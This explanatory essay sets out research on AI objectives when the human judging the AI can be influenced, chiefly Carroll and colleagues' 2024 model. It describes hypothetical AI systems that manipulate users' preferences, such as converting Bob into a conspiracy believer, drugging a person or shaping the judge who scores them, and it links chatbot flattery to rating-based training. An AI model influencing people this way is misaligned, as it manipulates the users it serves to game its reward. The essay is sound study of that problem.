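Even an honest AI assistant changes the people it helps, so a ban on manipulative techniques still leaves its designers to choose which version of a person it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers in a mathematical model. It begins with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any unhealthy food she requests in future. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health until she no longer minds. She would end up truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

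### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI acts, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function gives the step a score. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change by adding the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how the person rates things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Their model has five parts:

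- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could reach
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after action a
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step

In the reservoir example, θ would be the aspiration level. The model scores a flooded house at 5 before aspirations fall and 7 afterwards, but doesn't determine which score the AI should use.

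Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the inaction baseline. Let π₀ be the policy of always doing nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀),

that is, if it changes how the person's outlook is likely to develop. Preventing a change that would have happened anyway therefore counts as influence. So does changing someone by accident. Their test for an influence incentive is whether every policy that is best by an objective influences the person.

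### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he changes back if the AI does nothing. The original Bob never wants to see such content, even if he were to become a believer, while the believer always wants it. The first time the AI shows it, the original Bob rates that step −100. By the next step he is a believer, and he rates that step and every later one +100.

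The appendix is not quite consistent about what inaction scores. It gives 10 a step in an example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical to Bob's, but one of their lists of best policies fits a score of 0 better. With 10, the first three steps are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the AI shows the content | −100 | +100 | +100 |
| Running total | −100 | 0 | +100 |
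| Running total if the AI does nothing | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A floor on the total over three steps, set at what inaction would have scored, permits the conversion, because 100 is more than 30. A floor on every step blocks it. With a floor on the total over two steps, the result depends on the disputed number, since a total of 0 breaches a floor of 20 but meets a floor of 0. Whether the AI may turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist therefore depends on how often someone checks his score. A floor checked by a yearly survey would also permit the conversion if all of it took place between two interviews.

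Neither floor would stop influence that Bob doesn't mind while it is happening. Suppose the AI starts with documentaries about real scandals, which he rates 10, and moves towards conspiracy videos so gradually that he rates each new video at least as highly as the last. No step scores below inaction, but Bob still ends up with the same conspiracy beliefs.

### Judging by present, initial or natural preferences

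The most familiar objective adds up the scores that people give at the time:

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. It is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time optimise something like this, and so would a chatbot trained to get a thumbs-up after each reply, as in the experiments in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024). If the AI plans more than two steps ahead, it maximises this objective by converting Bob.

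One could reply that the original Bob would have scored the conversion much lower than −100 if it were really so bad. But then the believer could raise his own scores in response, and this bidding would have no natural stopping point.

Another of their examples is more damaging, because the AI overrules the person even though both versions of the person agree. Suppose the AI can give someone a mood drug.

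| | No dose | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by the person when sober | 5 | 0 |
| Rated by the person when drugged | 25 | 20 |

The person prefers no dose by five points, whether sober or drugged. But the drugged person rates everything 20 points higher, so an AI maximising real-time reward gives the drug at every step except the last. Over four steps it collects 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65 points, against 20 for leaving the person alone. A hedonist may think this is the right result if the person really feels that much better. However, comparing the totals assumes that a 20 from the drugged person means more satisfaction than a 5 from the sober one. The drug could produce the same numbers by changing how the person uses the scale, without making them feel any better.

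Initial reward instead scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start. The AI then seems to have nothing to gain from changing people, because it ignores their later preferences. This works for the original Bob, and the AI leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a believer when the AI learned his preferences, the AI keeps him one, and if he ever drifts back to his old outlook, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user who endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it periodically may not help, because by then the user may repeat the preferences it has kept in place.

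This objective can also push people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. Judged by his initial ambition, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, although he then rates his life at −10 at every step. An even lower rating wouldn't change the best policy, because the objective ignores what he thinks once he is a poet. A floor based on what people wanted at a reference date would have the same fault.

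The third approach judges each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the AI. In symbols, the score for step t is

Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π₀) × R_θ(step t).

People can then change their minds at their own pace, and the AI gains nothing by hurrying them or holding them back. The penalty in the recommender simulation relied partly on this idea. Under this objective, the AI leaves Bob alone but makes Derek a poet, because Derek would have gone on longing to be one without the AI. An AI tutor also gets no credit for anything that only an educated student would value. In the poor village from the section on Bengal, where people have an aspiration level of 1, the AI would judge its work by that level as long as nobody else taught them to expect more.

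### All eight objectives compared

The table gives the best policy for Bob, if he starts out as his original self, and for Derek.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then lets him stop just before the end | Lets the AI shape its own judge |
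| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Locks in old preferences, however unhappy the result |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Gives no credit for helping people grow faster or further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not influence them at all | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
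| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as the right one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

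Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight. An AI with this objective converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because the new believer gives the score. It keeps Derek writing and stops just before the end, presumably so that the Derek who gives the final score again longs to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a reply after reading it, and think this may explain why chatbots flatter.

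Privileged reward works well if the chosen version is wise. One proposal of this kind, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), would have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But nobody can ask such people what they want, and even a good choice of judge can lead to influence that the person choosing didn't intend, as with Derek.

### Planning further ahead

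Real-time reward converts Bob only when the AI plans at least three steps ahead, so it might seem safer to make AI systems short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the opposite case. It covers any finite model with these features:

- The person has two possible outlooks and begins with the old one.
- Every action has a certain result.
- The AI can reach a point where a particular action changes the person's outlook, and the change is permanent.
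- In the long run, the new outlook can give higher average scores per step than the old one could ever give without the change.

Under these conditions, if the AI plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person. Bringing about the change loses reward only once, while the total gain from it grows with every step. If the change loses 1,000 points and then adds one extra point per step, the AI makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he changes back if the AI does nothing, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

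The theorem is about an AI that maximises a score. A welfare floor has a similar weakness if it applies to total welfare over a long period, because later gains have more time to make up for what the person disliked at the start.

Shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem, since some influence brings immediate reward. Clickbait gets the next click but makes users trust the feed less afterwards, so a recommender that considers only the next step will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube tried longer planning partly for this reason. But a longer horizon could also let a system learn to addict people. In one invented case in the appendix, influence is the best policy only if the AI plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead.

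It can also be hard to know how far ahead a system is effectively planning. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, always the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its engineers keep retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that if its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will end up choosing videos as if it had planned the whole session.

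### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once exercise has energized her, she rates a nudge +100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired and will resent it.

Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. But Carroll and colleagues describe the two cases as mathematically identical, so any objective that depends only on the model's numbers has to treat them alike. It can't rule out converting Bob without also ruling out nudging Diana.

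A fuller model could include the difference, such as the fact that exercise is good for Diana or that conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information for every kind of influence an AI might have. The desert city's garden and the plastic trees raised the same difficulty.

### A floor that every self must accept

The last objective, ParetoUD, is a welfare floor in its strictest form. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that version θ of a person would expect to give if the AI followed policy π from start to finish. The AI may follow π only if

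EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ.

The AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would rate the result at least as good as inaction. Carroll and colleagues call such a policy "unambiguously desirable". If several policies pass, the AI must not choose one when another passing policy is better for some version and worse for none.

The rule blocks Bob's conversion because the original Bob's preferences still count after he has changed. Over three steps, the original Bob would give the conspiracy content −300 and inaction 30. The believer he becomes would give them 300 and −300, but his approval can't make up for the original Bob's objection. The rule compares each version's scores only with that version's other scores, so it doesn't need to assume that a 7 means the same to both, and neither gains by exaggerating.

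It works well against lowered aspirations too. If the AI can shift people's aspiration level between 5 and 3, both versions have a say about the reservoir:

| | No reservoir | Flooded house | Flooded, then fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration level 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Aspiration level 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

An ordinary floor compares the 7 in the top left with the 7 that contented families give their flooded houses, so it registers no loss. The every-self floor compares scores only within a row, and flooding lowers the score by two points in both rows, so the AI has to repair the houses. The rule would also protect the wild trees, because the generation that valued them would score the plastic ones at 15 instead of 30.

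The rule can allow influence. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage one of the two careers. Such agreement is rare, and in most of the other examples the rule permits only inaction. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations as well. Carroll and colleagues admit the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

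The rule can also be too permissive, as another of their examples shows. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but would like to drink two, and he rates this situation −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI can get him to drink two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. The Charlie who aims for two would rate drinking two units 0, and the more anxious versions also prefer two units to one. Every version therefore approves, and the every-self floor selects the scare. But the frightened Charlie rates his life −5, because he now worries about water all the time. The floor doesn't count this worry, because his anxiety is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels out. An ordinary welfare floor would register the fall from −1 to −5, which is a reason to use both floors.

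### The every-self floor in a whole society

If the AI could bring about three versions of each person in a town of 1,000, the rule would give each version a veto, making 3,000 in all. Even if each version had only a 0.1 per cent chance of objecting to a new hospital, the chance that none objected would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, about 5 per cent.

Some of those versions would have extreme values. If an AI could persuade a resident that all modern medicine is a sin, it would need that version of the resident to approve the hospital, even if it never intended to persuade anyone. A more powerful AI could bring about more versions of people, so it would be allowed to do less. That may be a sensible precaution, but it would let a version of someone who may never exist block treatment for patients. Removing the unreasonable versions would solve this, but someone would have to decide which versions were reasonable,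 as with privileged reward.

Inaction is also hard to define. Carroll and colleagues take its meaning for granted in most of their examples. In the clickbait case, a feed has to show something, so they count showing ordinary news as inaction and say the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For an AI that already runs part of an economy, this choice could determine what the floor allows. Suppose the AI operates the pumps that keep a valley dry, and conditions in the houses would drop from 7 to 4 without them. A reservoir that lowers conditions to 5 is then better than inaction for every version of every resident, so the floor allows it. The more a society depends on an AI, the worse inaction becomes and the lower the floor drops. Using the year before the AI arrived as the baseline would avoid this, but it would hold the AI responsible for every drought and recession since.

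People not yet born are even harder to include. In the model, a version of a person can rate an outcome in which that version never exists, so future residents could in principle vote on the reservoir, even those who will exist only if the AI builds it. But the AI can do almost nothing if everyone who could possibly be born has a veto, and if only the living have one, the floor doesn't protect anyone born later.

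Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could treat a society as a single judge whose combined preferences change over time. This would greatly reduce the number of vetoes. But if the combined preference is an average, the AI can again offset some people's losses with other people's gains.

### Taking the reward out of influence

One alternative is to let the AI change people but never reward it for doing so. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name path-specific objectives. An action can affect a score by several routes. Flooding a house lowers the score through people's conditions, and a campaign for modest living raises it through their aspirations. Designers mark the route through aspirations as off limits and train the AI on a model of the world in which aspirations stay at 5 whatever it does. A flooded house then scores 5, and only repairs bring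 the score back to 7.

This is much less restrictive than the every-self floor, because the AI can do anything useful that works through conditions. But it only makes the AI indifferent to changing people, so if the cheapest repair scheme happens to leave families feeling helpless and expecting less, the AI has no reason to avoid it. Farquhar and colleagues called a situation "stable" if such side effects are harmless. Carroll and colleagues say their simulated recommender showed that many real settings don't seem to be stable, which is why they count accidental changes as influence.

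Designers would also need to know how people's aspirations would have developed without the AI. Because the AI serves those aspirations, Carroll and colleagues group the approach with natural shifts reward, and it has the same problem in the cases of Derek and the poor village.

### Protecting what people are able to do

A floor could instead protect people's power to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an AI that neither knows nor guesses anyone's actual goals. It considers a wide range of goals a person might have and estimates V(g), the chance that the person would achieve goal g if they tried. Their power, in bits, is

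W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)².

Someone who can bring about any one of four outcomes with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Squaring the chances gives reliable options more weight. If the person has only a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of four goals, the squared chances add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Lowering people's aspirations doesn't help an AI that has to keep this number up. If a flood takes away two of a family's four options, their power drops from 2 bits to 1, whether or not they still want a dry house. Sedating or misleading people would also lower their power, because the estimate of V(g) accounts for how clearly they can think and what they know. The measure resembles Sen's capabilities, but Heitzig and Potham want to avoid listing the important capabilities.

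The drawback is that they treat all goals alike. If the model counts a red front door and a blue one as separate goals, the AI could take away two dry houses, offer two new colours of door, and report that the family still has 2 bits. Somebody has to do most of the work of writing a list, which is deciding which differences between outcomes are worth counting.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power by adding up −2^(−W) for everyone, where W is a person's power in bits, and the AI tries to maximize this sum over time. They chose this formula partly to protect a person's last choice. Taking someone from 1 bit (two options) to 0 lowers the sum by ½. A gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can't fully make up for this, but gains to two others can. If three people have two options each, the sum is −½ − ½ − ½ = −1.5. If the AI takes away one person's choice and gives the others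 eight options each, the sum rises to −1 − ⅛ − ⅛ = −1.25. A rule that nobody's power may fall below its level at the reference date would forbid this.

The formula is also meant for a fixed group of people. Each person adds a negative number to the sum. If the group could change, every birth would lower the sum, and an AI could get a better result by discouraging births.

### Limits on how people may change

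None of these proposals says much about what a good change would look like. *Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should set rules for it. It proposes five constraints:

- The AI should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person should endorse how things went when they look back at the end.
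- The AI's influence should stay within a budget.
- The AI should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

The budget is the most precise of these. At each step t, Δ(t) is the distance between the person's expected preferences with the AI and their expected preferences under some baseline. The AI must keep Δ(t) below a fixed limit at every step and the sum of Δ(t) over all steps below a total, B. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor it could be a human tutor, which would let the AI change students about as much as a teacher does.

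As written, though, the formula has some odd effects. If an AI lowers someone's aspirations by 0.1 and keeps them there, it uses 0.1 of the budget every year, so a budget of 1 is gone after ten years. A programme that gave people a lasting love of reading would also use up the budget every year, unless the baseline included it. The limit on each step restricts how far the person has moved from the baseline, although it is meant to control the speed of change. Because Δ compares expected preferences, it could be zero for an AI that tossed a coin to decide whether to make someone much more or much less demanding.

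The other constraints would rule out some of what the budget misses, but not the truthful programmes about happy families in small, damp houses, if the families later endorsed what had happened to them. Relying on that later endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since the AI may have shaped the person who looks back, and only the budget limits how much. *Constructive Alignment* also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for people whose preferences are already moving towards addiction or violence, because leaving them alone would do harm.

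### Which changes are legitimate?

The researcher Nora Ammann calls the underlying question the problem of legitimate value change. People's values can change for good reasons, so an AI would do harm by freezing them, but if it were free to change them, it could make people want anything. Roughly, she judges a change by how it happens. It is legitimate to the extent that people can direct it themselves, and illegitimate to the extent that something undermines their ability to do so. Unlike Bob, someone who takes a course in the hope of learning to love opera directs the change, even though they can't yet appreciate what they will come to love.

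This distinguishes Bob from Diana better than their scores do, at least if Diana signed up for the trainer herself. It also explains what was right about the programme in Andhra Pradesh. The women there hadn't asked anyone to raise their expectations, but they discussed their situation and could have rejected what they heard.

Carroll and colleagues had hoped to ask only whether every version of a person approves, without deciding which influence is legitimate. They conclude that such judgments are hard to avoid, because a rule without them mostly permits inaction. But Ammann's test is hard to apply to an AI that people rely on for information and advice. Their ability to direct their own lives depends partly on the AI, and people whose expectations it has gradually lowered may sincerely feel that they chose to want less. An auditor would have to examine years of what the AI told them and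 what it left out.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI should meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects, rather than serve anyone's preferences directly. We already judge doctors and teachers this way. A doctor may relieve a patient's distress, but not to cover up the doctor's own mistake, and a teacher may change what pupils care about, but not to make them easier to teach. A similar standard could forbid an AI that manages housing from running campaigns about how people ought to live, and nobody would need to calculate what every version of every tenant would think.

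No existing profession has as much reach as an AI that runs an economy, so negotiators would have few precedents. They would also bring their present expectations, and as Sen argued about families, people who ask for little tend to get a worse deal. The residents of the poor village might accept a standard that their neighbours would refuse. If an AI had been advising them for years, it might have helped teach them to ask for little.
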